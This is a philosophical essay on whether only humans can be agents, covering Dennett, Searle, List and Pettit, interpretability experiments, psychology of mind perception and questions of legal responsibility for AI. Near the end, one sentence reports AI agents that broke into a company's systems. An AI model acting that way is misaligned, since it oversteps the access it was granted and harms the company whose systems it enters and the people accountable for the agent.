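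Smaller lists do exist, such as the tables programmers have compiled that cover practically every chess position with seven pieces or fewer. A program that plays from such a table looks up the move that wins soonest instead of calculating ahead. Dennett's point about size does not apply to this program, and the chess player has to count it as an agent, even though its good moves were all found before the game began. She may accept this, but then she should also admit that she would count the Aunt Bertha machine as an agent if there were room to build it.

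### Thirsty lawns

In philosophy, "intentionality" covers more than acting on purpose. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, define it as aboutness, which a belief about icebergs has and an iceberg lacks. John Searle argued in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that some things have intentionality intrinsically and others only behave as if they did. A man who has drunk nothing all day is literally thirsty, but a lawn described as thirsty only needs water. Searle added that sentences have a third, derived kind, which comes from how people use them. In his view, the chess program wants to save its queen only in the as-if sense in which the lawn is thirsty. He warned that if we ignore the difference, we will have to say that water running downhill is trying to reach the bottom.

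Dennett had already argued, against earlier statements of Searle's view, that our own intentionality is no more intrinsic than a machine's. In a 1987 essay he described an American drinks machine that enters a certain state when someone inserts a quarter. If a metal slug puts it into that state, it has made a mistake. The machine is then shipped to Panama, where a new owner has chosen it because it accepts the quarter-balboa, a coin of the same size and weight. The same state now indicates a quarter-balboa, and the machine makes a mistake if an American quarter triggers it, although nothing inside it has changed. Dennett thought that natural selection similarly gave our own inner states their functions, and that no further fact settles what they are really about.

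If he is right, Searle cannot say that human thoughts have their meaning independently of anything outside them. But the example is also awkward for the chess player, because the machine accepts both coins in both countries, so you can predict everything it does without knowing which coin it is supposed to detect. Its owner's purposes determine that, if anything does. Someone who thinks that such facts about history and use determine what a system's states are about has a naturalistic criterion that isn't predictive.

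Searle's lawn is also an easy case for the predictive criterion. Calling the lawn thirsty tells us only that it will turn brown without water and recover with it, which we already knew. A thirsty dog remembers where the pond is, learns which tap drips, and scratches at the door when it can't reach either. Attributing thirst to the dog helps us predict all of this, so much of the contrast between the dog and the lawn shows in their behaviour. The hard cases for the chess player are those in which behaviour is rich but we still doubt that any mental state lies behind it. Searle's distinction gives a name to that doubt, but he has no outward test for resolving it.

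### A better predictor

Another difficulty comes from Nozick, who imagined Martians able to predict the stock market particle by particle. The predictive criterion seems to give them no reason to count us as agents. Dennett replied that they would miss a real pattern in what a stockbroker does.

This shows that there is something to find in the stockbroker whether or not anyone looks for it, but not that the intentional description is *better* than its rivals. Which description is better depends on how we weigh accuracy against effort, and the Martians find physics effortless. The chess player could say that the broker is an agent for us but not for the Martians. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online essay on Dennett and AI safety, similarly proposes that we stop debating whether future AI systems will "be agents" and ask how much sense it makes to consider them as agents, given the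 information we have.

If she takes that view, the chess program could stop being an agent for her once she learned to calculate its moves, even though the program had not changed. Most people who ask whether something is an agent want to know about the thing itself, and would be surprised if the answer depended on how much they knew about programming.

She could instead drop the comparison and count anything with the pattern as an agent. The broker would then be an agent whatever the Martians can do. But she would need another way to exclude things that we can describe perfectly well in terms of beliefs and desires but for which we have a simpler account.

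Another complaint is that the criterion is circular. Only something that makes predictions can take the intentional stance, so we seem to need an agent before anything can count as one. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* may look especially vulnerable, because it suggests that we think of ourselves as having beliefs and desires only because some parts of our minds take the stance towards other parts. The complaint fails because a pattern can exist without an observer, and a predictor does not need to be an agent. For example, Orseau and colleagues' calculation compares agent and device descriptions of a triangle's path, and we don't have to attribute desires to the formula to use it.

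### Stones, light and thermostats

If an agent is anything whose behavior we can predict from beliefs and desires, the world may contain far too many agents. We can rule out a stone on a hillside, much as Dennett ruled out his lectern, because a simpler description predicts its behavior equally well. Friction and gravity are enough to explain why the stone will stay put, so attributing a desire to stay there would add nothing to the prediction.

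A more interesting case is a ray of light passing from air into water. In 1662 Pierre de Fermat showed that one can predict how it bends by assuming that it takes the quickest route. Light travels more slowly in water, so it goes a little further through the air to shorten the slow part of the journey, as a lifeguard runs along the beach before she starts to swim. This makes light sound like an agent in a hurry. But if θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles the ray makes with a line perpendicular to the surface, and v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of light in air and water, the same path follows from a short equation that mentions no destination:

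sin θ₁ / sin θ₂ = v₁ / v₂

The agent description predicts light's path no better than the equation does, so light does not qualify as an agent. But someone who knew Fermat's principle and not the equation would have had to call light an agent, then stop calling it one after learning the equation. A comparison excludes only the things for which we have found a good rival description. Orseau and colleagues' general theory avoids this problem by including every possible computer program among the rivals, but nobody can run that comparison.

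The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, thinks the comparison excludes chess computers too. We could describe the computer as considering the legal moves and choosing the one that best serves its goal. We could also describe it as a system whose states are board positions, with a fixed rule that takes it from each position to the next. The second description includes no choices or goals, so List sees no need for the first. He says the same of the thermostat, and concludes that we should not attribute free will to a system unless treating it as a choice-making agent is clearly better than not doing so.

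Perhaps the best reply, which List mentions in a footnote, is that we have not eliminated the goal if we can state the fixed rule only by referring to it. There are more than 10⁴⁴ legal chess positions, so nobody could write the rule out as a list. The short way to state it is that the computer plays whichever move scores highest on the function its programmers gave it, and List called that function its goal. The equation for light can be stated without a goal. The comparison therefore works better than its critics suggest, because it excludes stones and rays of light, leaves thermostats on the borderline and counts the chess program as an agent. Someone who is sure that the chess program is not an agent needs a reason other than the complaint that the predictive criterion counts everything as an agent.

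### Barometers

Fermat's contemporary Claude Clerselier accepted the mathematics of Fermat's principle, but objected that nature cannot act on a preference for the quickest route and that the principle could not be the cause of anything. His complaint was that a rule can predict what happens without identifying what causes it.

When a barometer's needle falls, a storm is probably on the way, but the needle doesn't cause the storm. Low pressure causes both, and pushing the needle down wouldn't change the weather. Perhaps the beliefs and desires we ascribe to a system are likewise good signs of what it will do but don't cause it.

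We can test whether an attributed belief or goal affects behaviour by trying to change it. Suppose a woman takes her umbrella because, we say, she believes it is going to rain. If a friend shows her a new forecast of dry weather, she leaves the umbrella at home. Changing her belief changes what she does, whereas pushing a barometer's needle does not change the weather. The chess program passes a similar test. If its programmer lowers the value it assigns to a queen from nine points to one, it will start swapping its queen for knights. But the Aunt Bertha machine has no setting that would make it forgive the neighbour. The programmers would have to rewrite every stored conversation in which he comes up. The three cases look alike if we only watch, but interference shows that the woman's belief and the value assigned to the queen are states that affect behaviour, and that the machine has no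 such state corresponding to Aunt Bertha's grudge.

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, raised a related problem in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*. People who fear that powerful AI will cause a catastrophe usually argue that it will have goals and pursue them in ways nobody has seen before. If "it has goals" means only that we can reliably predict it by ascribing goals to it, the evidence for that comes from situations we have observed, none of which was a catastrophe. Shah asks why ascribing goals works in those situations, and why we should expect it to keep working in very different ones. He thinks the answer has to come from something other than successful predictions, such as the details of the mechanism or what is known about the kinds of system that training tends to produce.

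The essay's author answered that we can require the ascribed beliefs and goals to predict the system's behavior in new situations as well as old ones. We would then need further assumptions about how the system works to explain why those predictions should hold. In this view, the assumptions supplement the intentional stance but do not replace it as an account of what we mean by "agent". The essay also says that understanding how a system works inside seems the best way to predict what it will do in unfamiliar conditions.

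The reply saves the definition but creates another problem. Suppose two chess programs have always played the same moves, but one is given the rules and searches for ways to win, while the other has learned to imitate records of the first one's games. If the rules change so that a stalemated player wins, the first program will start trying to get itself stalemated, and the second will play as before. Before the change, treating either one as a player who wanted to win predicted its moves equally well. If "agent" covers only behaviour we have seen, both programs were agents before the change, but calling them agents gave us no basis for predicting how they would play after it. If the term also covers new situations, no record of successful predictions can establish that a program is an agent, and examining how it works may be more informative than watching another thousand games.

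### Evidence of something real

Several philosophers, including List, accept that predictive success is good evidence of agency but deny that agency consists in it. He thinks Dennett makes agency sound as if it depends largely on the observer. In List's view, if we cannot explain what a system does without treating it as an agent, that is evidence that it really is one, just as the success of theories that assume gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

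List applies this to free will, which he thinks requires acting on beliefs and desires, having alternatives to choose from, and controlling what one does. Control offers a better reply to the Martians than Dennett's. Suppose a committee member raises his arm to vote yes. If he had not intended to vote yes, he would not have raised it. If he had had the same intention in slightly different circumstances, he would still have raised it. List concludes that the man's intention made the difference, rather than the exact state of his neurons, since he would still have voted yes if a few of them had fired differently. The Martians could predict the vote from the neurons, but to know what would change it, they would have to find out what he wanted, however fast they could calculate.

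On List's account, an agent can have alternatives even if the laws of physics are deterministic. Imagine a system with four exact states, in which state 1 always leads to state 3 and state 2 always leads to state 4. A coarser description might count both 1 and 2 as deliberating, 3 as accepting and 4 as refusing. At that level, deliberating can lead to either accepting or refusing, even though each exact starting state has only one possible result. List thinks that choices belong to the coarser level. A tossed coin also has two possible results at a coarse level, so having alternatives is not enough to make something an agent. Alternatives matter only for a system that acts on beliefs and desires.

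List's way of deciding which systems are agents is in some tension with his aim that agency should not depend on us. He says that if an AI system is so complex that nobody can feasibly explain it without treating it as an agent, we have the same reason to attribute agency to it as we have with people. But what is feasible depends on us. He can answer that evidence is always relative to what somebody knows, and that a system may be an agent before anyone has evidence for it. In that case, he should also be more cautious about the chess computer. If we can explain its moves without mentioning choices, we lack one reason to think that it chooses, but we have not shown that it doesn't.

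In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Philip Pettit say more directly what has to be inside an agent. They set out three conditions: an agent has states that represent how things are, it has states that specify how it requires things to be, and it can process these states so that it steps in when the world does not match what it requires. Their example is a small robot on a table that stands cylinders upright again when they fall over. A list of responses would not obviously meet these conditions, however well it imitated the robot, because nothing in it need represent the position of a cylinder. A thermostat seems to meet them in a very modest way, so the conditions do not draw a sharper lower boundary than the comparison of descriptions did.

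List and Pettit developed these conditions mainly to apply them to groups. Suppose three directors will close a factory only if it is losing money and nobody can repair it.

| | Is it losing money? | Is it beyond repair? | Should we close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cora | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority view is inconsistent even though each director's view is consistent. If the company adopted whatever most directors thought, it would hold that the factory met both conditions for closing and also that it should stay open. To act sensibly over time, it needs a procedure for avoiding such contradictions. It might have the directors vote on each condition and then do whatever follows from the results. It would then close the factory, although two of the three directors think it should not. Anyone who predicted the company's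 action from what most directors wanted would wrongly expect the factory to stay open. To predict correctly, you have to know what the company itself has concluded, and it can conclude something only because it has this procedure.

### Looking for beliefs and plans

If agency depends on something inside a system, researchers should be able to look for it, and they have started to do so in neural networks. Ward's *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) gives two tests for whether an AI system is an agent: whether it is useful to describe it as having beliefs and goals, and whether it adapts robustly across many environments to achieve coherent goals. Ward regards the tests as essentially equivalent, but a system can pass one and fail the other. It is useful to describe the Aunt Bertha machine as having beliefs while it is chatting, but it cannot adapt to other tasks. Ward also cites a 2024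 proof by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that any system which copes well enough with a wide range of changes must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. But their proof recovers the model from the system's choices, and a big enough list of the same choices would yield the same model. The theorem therefore does not establish whether a system consults a model or only behaves as if it did.

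To find that out, researchers have to examine the mechanism. One method is to record a network's internal activity while it processes sentences known to be true or false, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested two such methods in *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025). Probes that did well on ordinary sentences did much worse when the researchers inserted a "not". A probe that tracked what the model took to be true should have worked on these sentences too. As in the barometer example, these probes had apparently detected something that merely tends to accompany truth in the training sentences.

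According to List, Levinstein and Herrmann think it a live possibility that a language model would develop beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps it to predict the next word, and they call the question largely empirical. In a 2024 companion paper, they proposed four standards for calling an internal state a belief. It should be accurate, coherent with the system's other states and uniform across different subjects, and the system should use it, a standard the barometer fails.

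Some experiments have met that standard by interfering with a network. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network of the chess program Leela, which can choose strong moves without searching ahead. In positions with one clearly best line, a probe could identify the best move two turns later from the network's activity with 92% accuracy. Disturbing the activity connected with that future move impaired the network's choice of current move far more than disturbing the activity on most other squares. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic examined how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet. Before the model began the line, they found activity corresponding to "rabbit", the word the line would end with. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they replaced it with activity for "green", the model wrote a line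 that led up to "green".

These results help the chess player explain why a network like Leela's plays as if it had looked ahead, which prediction alone could not do. In some positions, the network represents future moves and its choice depends on them. The results do not establish that the network wants to win, because the experiments found something like a plan, and a plan is only part of what she ascribes when she says that a program wants to protect its queen. Ward considers a wider range of evidence about language models and calls that evidence "surprisingly inconclusive".

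Success with a probe should not become the sole criterion either. Nobody has found where a person's brain stores the belief that the shops close at six, and we do not wait for that discovery before deciding whether people act. The inner facts that matter may be spread through a system and hard to pick out. The experiments show that questions about those facts have answers, and that the answers can differ between two systems that behave alike. This is enough to refute the claim that only prediction counts. Dennett could still reply that he cares only about patterns in behaviour, but he would then have to treat the program that looks ahead and the program that looks things up as agents in the same sense.

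None of this supports the theologian or the neurologist in restricting agency to humans. List applies his conditions to companies and AI systems, and he thinks it plausible that great apes have free will. The little robot that rights its cylinders meets List and Pettit's conditions for agency. Block tried to prevent people from reading his argument as a defence of human privilege. He imagines Martians who trade with us, enjoy our films and write for our journals. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds process information quite differently from ours, as if two teams of engineers had made different decisions at every stage. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent. His argument rules out one way of producing the behaviour, reading it off a list, but leaves open how many other ways there are and who or what might use them.

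## Whether common conviction about human agency is evidence

Before he offered a theory of intelligence, Block expected readers to agree that a machine talking from a list has no intelligence. The theologian and the neurologist can similarly argue that nearly everyone feels sure that people act and machines merely run, and that a conviction so widely shared must be some evidence that it is true. To assess this argument, we need to know what people believe, which psychologists have tried to measure, and why they believe it.

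### Triangles that fight

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked a first group of 34 women to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, mostly people but in two cases birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight. The one student who kept almost entirely to geometry still called the large triangle "he" near the end.

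Heider and Simmel told a second group, of 36, to interpret the shapes as people, so its answers don't show how readily people do so unprompted. But the group's members agreed surprisingly often. Thirty-five called the large triangle aggressive or something similar, and 33 said that the disc went into the house for protection or out of fear. A third group, of 44, saw the film backwards. Nearly all of them still described human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one, the large triangle is a prisoner and the disc has come to kill him. The second group's agreement therefore depended a lot on how the shapes moved, and not only on what students like to imagine.

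*Rethinking personhood and agency* (2026), a conceptual paper in *Frontiers in Psychology*, cites Heider and Simmel's film as evidence that we tend to detect agency where there is none. I think it is weaker evidence than it looks. The students who described the shapes as lovers may not have believed it, just as people can retell a cartoon without believing that mice talk. One student joked about "lovers in the two-dimensional world". There was also some agency behind the movements, since the film-makers moved the pieces by hand between exposures. Heider and Simmel themselves wrote that the triangles "fight", because a purely geometrical description would have been too hard to follow. Their choice is a good illustration of why we take what Dennett calls the intentional stance.

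People do not always start by seeing an agent, either. In *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds to robots*, Baker, Li and colleagues (2024) review experiments in which participants read that a person, robot or computer had picked one of two objects, which then swapped places. Anyone who thinks the chooser wanted that object should expect it to follow the object to its new place. Participants expected this of a person much more than of a robot or a computer. In a related study, those who answered fastest distinguished most sharply between humans and machines. So the claim that people see agents everywhere is too strong. Whether they see one depends a lot on whether they are watching something move or reading about what kind of thing it is.

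### God, a baby and a robot

*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) is the best-known survey of how people think about minds. Visitors to a website compared thirteen characters two at a time, including a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a five-month-old baby, a five-year-old girl, several adults, God and a robot called Kismet. Each survey used one question, such as which character was more capable of feeling pain, for all 78 possible pairs. Gray and her colleagues analysed 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people, 70% of whom were Christian.

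They then looked for abilities that went together, meaning that a character who scored high on one tended to score high on the others. They found two groups. The first, which they called "experience", included hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. The second, which they called "agency", included self-control, morality, memory, planning, communication and thought.

God scored high on agency and low on experience, and the baby scored nearly the reverse. Theriault and Young (2014) write that we easily attribute sensations to babies while recognising that they are limited in forming and acting on intentions. The chimpanzee and the dog scored between the baby and the adults on agency. Kismet scored below adult humans on both dimensions, especially experience, according to *Edible agents with perceptible minds*, a study of how people feel about eating a moving gelatin robot.

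God's score shows that respondents did not think agency requires a human body or much capacity to feel. The humans-only thesis concerns only physical beings, so the score doesn't contradict it. But how people use a word is good evidence of what it means, even when it is poor evidence about the things they apply it to. So God, like dogs and cats, poses a difficulty for the neurologist's assumption that the standard examples of agents are all human.

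He could fairly reply that the survey's "agency" is closer to moral agency than to the capacity to act, since self-control and morality are its two strongest components. A character's agency score also correlated strongly (0.82) with how much respondents thought it would deserve punishment for causing a death. A baby who has learned to make a mobile move by kicking is acting, but she has little self-control and no morality. Desire fell mainly under experience, though Dennett and Davidson both treat it as part of what moves an agent. Because respondents only compared characters with each other, a low score for the frog doesn't mean anyone thought frogs have no agency.

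In the supplement to the survey, Gray and her colleagues report that more religious respondents gave more agency to God and less to the chimpanzee, the dog, the girl and the woman. The lower ratings for the girl and the woman don't fit the firmer line around humans that the theologian might expect religious people to draw. The pattern may partly result from the scoring, because each comparison that favours God counts against the other character, so people who rate God higher must on average rate the rest lower. Kismet is not among the characters whose agency ratings varied with religious belief. These differences also come from a set of 234 tests, of which 23 were statistically significant, and about 12 would be significant by chance at the usual threshold.

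Baker and colleagues tested whether thinking about God affects how people rate a robot's mind. They asked 122 Americans to write a few sentences on why someone might, or might not, believe in God. Participants then watched a short video in which a woman who has lost her keys finds a small robot holding them, and rated how far the robot had intentions, consciousness and so on. Those who had argued for belief gave it an average of 2.72 out of 7, and those who had argued against gave it 2.18. In a second experiment, with 115 people and a longer list of questions, the difference was reversed, at 2.97 against 3.36. Arguing about whether baseball is America's national sport had much the same effect, so the difference may not have come from thinking about God. In neither experiment did participants' own religiosity directly affect their ratings. The samples are too small to rule out a modest effect,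 but I would not use these results to argue for or against the theologian.

### Skunks, raccoons and hidden natures

The neurologist's confidence that humans share a special inner nature may have a psychological explanation. Psychologists use "psychological essentialism" for the tendency to assume that living things of one kind share a hidden nature that makes them what they are. The term describes how people think, while the neurologist's essentialism is a claim about agents, so people could have this tendency even if there were no hidden natures.

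In experiments that Frank Keil published in 1989, children heard about a raccoon that doctors had dyed, painted with a white stripe and fitted with a sac of smelly stuff, so that it looked and smelled like a skunk. The youngest children tended to say it was now a skunk. By about the age of nine, most said it was still a raccoon. When the story was about a coffee pot made into a bird feeder, children of all ages accepted that it was now a bird feeder. In a 1991 paper, Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman reported signs of the same tendency in four-year-olds. They told the children about a baby kangaroo that grew up among goats, and the children generally still expected it to hop and have a pouch.

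This tendency would lead people to expect a hidden human nature that no machine could acquire by behaving like us, since a machine is like the coffee pot in the story rather than the raccoon. People are sometimes right to expect a hidden nature, as a dyed raccoon does keep its genes, but the expectation has also misled them. Most biologists deny that every member of a species must share some inner feature that no other species has, because species vary and change into one another. Gelman and others have found that people also attribute hidden natures to ethnic groups and the sexes, often wrongly. So the neurologist would probably find it obvious that something inside us makes us agents even if nothing inside us did.

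### When machines catch up

*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* (Simmons, 2023) describes how the psychologists Santoro and Monin tested in 2023 whether reading about AI changes which traits people consider essential to being human. The researchers listed ten traits that people think humans share with AI, such as using logic and language, and ten that people think only humans have, such as beliefs, desires and morality. A survey of 200 people confirmed the division. In the next study, about 800 people read an article on either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each trait is to being human.

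People who had read about AI rated the distinctively human traits as more essential but, contrary to Santoro and Monin's prediction, did not rate the shared traits as less essential. Several further experiments gave the same result. All the experiments were done before ChatGPT made language models familiar, and Santoro and Monin ask whether people who now use such systems every day would react the same way.

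Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, report results slightly different from Santoro and Monin's, from three experiments with 920 Chinese participants. In the first, one group read that robots such as ChatGPT have reached a remarkable level of agency, and another read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner have very little. Both groups then rated seven abilities, including planning and thought, from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The first group averaged 4.65 and the second 5.20. A second experiment found a similar drop for agency, but no change for feelings and other kinds of experience. Ratings therefore fell for the trait that machines had apparently gained, whereas in Santoro and Monin's studies they rose for the traits machines lack and did not change for the shared ones. Xu and colleagues think this is due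 to differences in method, since the earlier studies used abilities such as computation, which nobody has thought distinctively human for a long time.

They interpret the drop as a defence against a threat to human distinctiveness. But in the second experiment, participants' reported sense of threat accounted for only about a fifth of the drop. Some of the rest may be ordinary learning. Participants compare humans with robots on the scale, so someone who has just read that robots plan well has a good reason to move her answer towards the robots, even if she doesn't feel threatened.

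PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes experiments in which people who saw an emotional, dancing robot went on to view other people as less human. When the robot also had superhuman abilities such as X-ray vision, the effect reversed. So a capable machine can lead people either to defend the distinction between humans and machines or to think less of other humans, and psychologists can't yet predict very well which will happen.

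### What the origin of a belief can show

These findings do not by themselves show that either the theologian or the chess player is wrong. The theologian might argue that the chess player only thinks the program wants something because people see intentions in triangles, and the chess player might reply that the theologian only denies it because he feels threatened. As they stand, both arguments commit the genetic fallacy, which is to treat an account of where a belief came from as proof that it is false.

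The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines discovering that someone once slipped you a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. Napoleon did lose, so your belief is true. But if you believe it only because of the pill, you now have no reason to keep believing it, because another pill would have made you equally sure that he won. If you had already read about the battle in a history book, the pill would hardly matter, but otherwise you would need to check one.

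The fact that people hold a belief is evidence for it only if they would hold it less often if it were false. Suppose, with invented figures, that people get the impression of an agent from 99% of agents and from 60% of moving things that are not agents. If you start with even odds that something is an agent, the impression should raise your credence to 99/(99 + 60), or about 62%. If the second figure were also 99%, your credence should stay at 50%.

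This also shows why it matters so little that a conviction is common. If ten independent witnesses with those error rates all reported an agent, even odds would rise to about 150 to 1. But 33 students who watch the same film with the same inherited tendency are not independent. If the tendency misleads one of them, it will probably mislead the others, so their agreement adds little to any one student's report.

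However, we can call the tendency to attribute agency misleading only if we already know that some things are not agents. We know this about the cardboard triangles because we know who moved them. But people who say we attribute agency too freely to a bacterium or a chess program are assuming that these are not agents, which is the question in dispute.

The chess player does not have to rely on her impression either. A tendency to see agents everywhere would explain why she first thought of the program as an agent, but not why her predictions keep coming true. That tendency gives her more reason for doubt when she attributes more to the program than her predictions support. *Attribution of Selfhood Based on Simple Behavioral Cues*, a study from 2026, found that once one feature of a robot's behaviour suggested that it had a self, participants credited it with other features that it had not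 displayed. If she starts to think that the program is anxious about its queen, she should suspect that she is doing something similar.

The findings about threat weaken the theologian's doctrine less than the chess player might hope. Aquinas denied that animals choose centuries before ChatGPT existed, so a perceived threat from AI can't explain his view, and a shift of half a point on a seven-point scale doesn't explain why people already thought humans were special. The studies also measured beliefs about what is essential to being human, and someone can think that morality is essential to humans without thinking that only humans can act.

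A boundary around agency is more open to doubt if someone has moved it. Suppose a neurologist used to say that agency requires planning, but now says it requires feeling because machines have learned to plan. He would be choosing whatever machines still lack, so his choice would not be evidence about agency. He can avoid this charge by giving a reason for his criterion that doesn't mention machines, or by committing himself to it before anyone knows which machines will meet it. Descartes' conversation test deserves respect because he committed himself to it in this way.

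Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* that agency is a status others attribute to an individual in particular social settings, not a property the individual has. They note that people who share a language and a culture can disagree about whether a chatbot is an agent. On this view, common conviction would help to make something an agent, rather than being evidence that it already was one. Attributions certainly have effects, and they are worth studying for that reason. But if agency were only a matter of attribution, a society that regarded its slaves as mere instruments would have been right about them. It is more plausible that the slaves were agents and their owners were wrong.

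The theologian has another reason to be careful with arguments about the origins of beliefs. As Baker and colleagues note, some psychologists think that the readiness to detect agents also explains why people are predisposed to believe in gods. If this readiness discredits the chess player's belief that the program wants something, it threatens the theologian's belief in God too. Alvin Plantinga replies that if God exists, God may well have given us this tendency so that we would come to know him, in which case it does not mislead us. But a theologian who uses that reply can no longer dismiss other beliefs just because they come from the same tendency, so he has to show what else is wrong with the chess player's belief.

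## Whether responsibility is a reason to reserve agency to humans

In 2022 a man whose grandmother had died asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling to a funeral. The chatbot wrongly told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards, and the airline refused to pay. When he took the case to a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate him.

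Cases like this suggest a practical reason to reserve agency to humans that doesn't depend on souls or brains. If people call machines agents, the companies that make and use them may find it easier to blame the machines. Someone who makes this argument can accept all of the chess player's predictions.

### The argument from accountability

*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (Rehak, 2025) argues that describing AI systems as independent agents diverts attention from the companies and authorities that deploy them for their own purposes. In Rehak's view, agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of a different outcome, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. AI systems get their aims from outside, and ChatGPT can answer the same question in two ways because its developers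 built in some randomness. When a system fails to do its job, the manufacturer or operator modifies it, which Rehak takes as a further sign that it is a tool.

Some of these reasons are weak. Rehak says that internal representation is entirely absent, which is hard to reconcile with the experiments that changed what Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote by altering its representation of a rhyme it had not yet reached. People also retrain dogs and employees without thinking of them as tools. Responsibility is the most important condition here. If agency requires responsibility, then a baby who kicks to move a mobile is not an agent, and neither is a cat stalking a bird. Rehak seems to be describing moral agency. He and the Vatican may be right that machines lack it, but machines might still act in some lesser way.

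Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, distinguishes two conceptions of agency. On the mechanistic conception, which Dai draws from List and Pettit, an agent takes in information and acts on it in pursuit of a goal. A small robot can meet List and Pettit's conditions, and Dai thinks a language model plausibly meets them too, because its weights and current activity represent things, its training and the user's prompt give it a goal, and it acts by producing text.

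List and Pettit hold that only some agents can bear moral responsibility. Such an agent must face a choice between good and bad options, be able to judge them, and control which one it takes. Dai doubts that language models have enough control. A model can write "you should call an ambulance", but it has not called one, and at most it controls each piece of text, not the harm that may build up over millions of conversations. It is also unclear how anyone could penalise a model. Developers can alter it, but to do so they must already know how it ought to behave.

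Dai was writing in April 2024, mainly about systems that produce text. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe an AI agent that checks film times and reviews, considers what its user likes and buys a ticket. A system that could call the ambulance itself would have some of the control that Dai found missing. Chai and Railton also think restricting such a system's resources or freedom could work as a punishment, because it would learn from the setback. That might improve its behaviour, but someone it had injured could reasonably want more, such as a sincere apology.

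Dai draws the volitional conception of agency from the philosopher Charles Taylor. It holds that agency depends on what an agent cares about and what kind of being it hopes to become. A woman choosing between two restaurants may ask only which meal she would enjoy more. If she is tempted to let a colleague take the blame for her mistake, she may ask whether she wants to be a coward. Taylor calls the second kind of thinking "strong evaluation" and considers it distinctively human.

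Dai also distinguishes original purposes from derivative ones. A computer calculates a payroll only because people use it for that. If someone used the same program to calculate pi, the computer would be calculating pi instead. He concludes that AI has only derivative purposes. Developers can train a model to evaluate its own answers against written principles, which looks a little like strong evaluation, but people wrote the principles.

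Taylor's example suits a payroll program better than a chess program. A chess program looks for winning moves whether a cheat uses it to win a tournament or a coach uses it to teach a pupil. Its designers gave it that goal, but the goal does not change with each new user. Taylor also says that animals have original purposes. If these are enough for agency, apes are agents, and if agency requires strong evaluation, babies are not. So neither conception supports the humans-only thesis.

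Dai herself argues only that we should examine the people who build AI systems, and how those people decide whose values count, instead of assessing the systems as if they were moral agents. The chess player could agree with this and still say that her program acts.

### Answering for what someone else does

Holding one party responsible for an act does not mean that nobody else did it or shares the blame. If a dog bites a postman, the owner may have to pay, even though the dog did the biting. Parents pay for the window that their four-year-old broke on purpose. An employer can be liable when a delivery driver hits a cyclist, even though the driver is a moral agent and may also be liable.

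Recognising agency can even increase what we expect of the people in charge. Under an old common-law rule, an owner who knows that her dog bites is liable for the next bite, however careful she was. She does not have to fence in a hammer, because it will not try to escape. Likewise, a company that releases a system able to make and carry out plans has more to guard against than one that sells spreadsheets. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on AI agents that had broken into a company's systems. It described what the agents were trying to achieve, while the public questions went to the developer.

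Chai and Railton accept that for now the producer or the user should answer for what an AI agent does, but they raise a harder case in which nobody seems to be at fault. A self-driving car has passed every safety test and the human in it has taken due care, yet the car makes a decision that causes an accident. Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, points out that American product law already makes manufacturers pay for defects however carefully they designed the product, because society benefits when a product's price includes the cost of its risks. Legislators could apply the same rule to autonomous machines without deciding whether the machines are agents.

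The rule would compensate the victim without giving her anyone to blame, but sometimes nobody is to blame, as when a healthy driver has a first heart attack at the wheel. Hooker would go further and stop asking who is responsible even when people do wrong. He thinks physical and social causes determine what we do, so we should look for incentives that work. Few people will want to give up that much, and separating agency from liability doesn't require it.

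### Whether a dangerous claim can be true

If talk of AI agents does help companies escape blame, that would be a good reason to avoid such talk, or to mention every time who was in charge, but not a reason to believe that the machines do not act. Similarly, a patient whose doctor tells him that his drinking has a genetic cause may stop trying to quit. She should choose her words with care, but the risk has no bearing on whether the cause is genetic.

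If agency were a status that people confer, as Timaite and Castelle hold, the consequences of attributing it to something would bear on whether that thing is an agent, because we could decline to confer it. Consequences can also bear on what we should mean by a word. If lawyers are exploiting the ambiguity of "agent", a legislature might sensibly reserve the word for those who can be sued, and biologists could still use it in their own sense.

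The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists should require more evidence for a hypothesis when wrongly accepting it would do more harm. By the same reasoning, a court should want very good evidence before it treats a machine as the culprit. But this is a rule about how sure the court needs to be. The court would also have to weigh the harm of the opposite mistake, denying agency to something that has it.

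### Persons by statute

The law has long recognised persons that have neither souls nor bodies. In 1612 the English judge Edward Coke wrote that corporations cannot commit treason or suffer excommunication, because they have no souls. They could still own property and go to court. Chai and Railton add that the authorities can fine a company, declare it bankrupt or break it up without assuming that it has a unified mind or moral feelings. They think AI agents could one day be accountable in much the same way.

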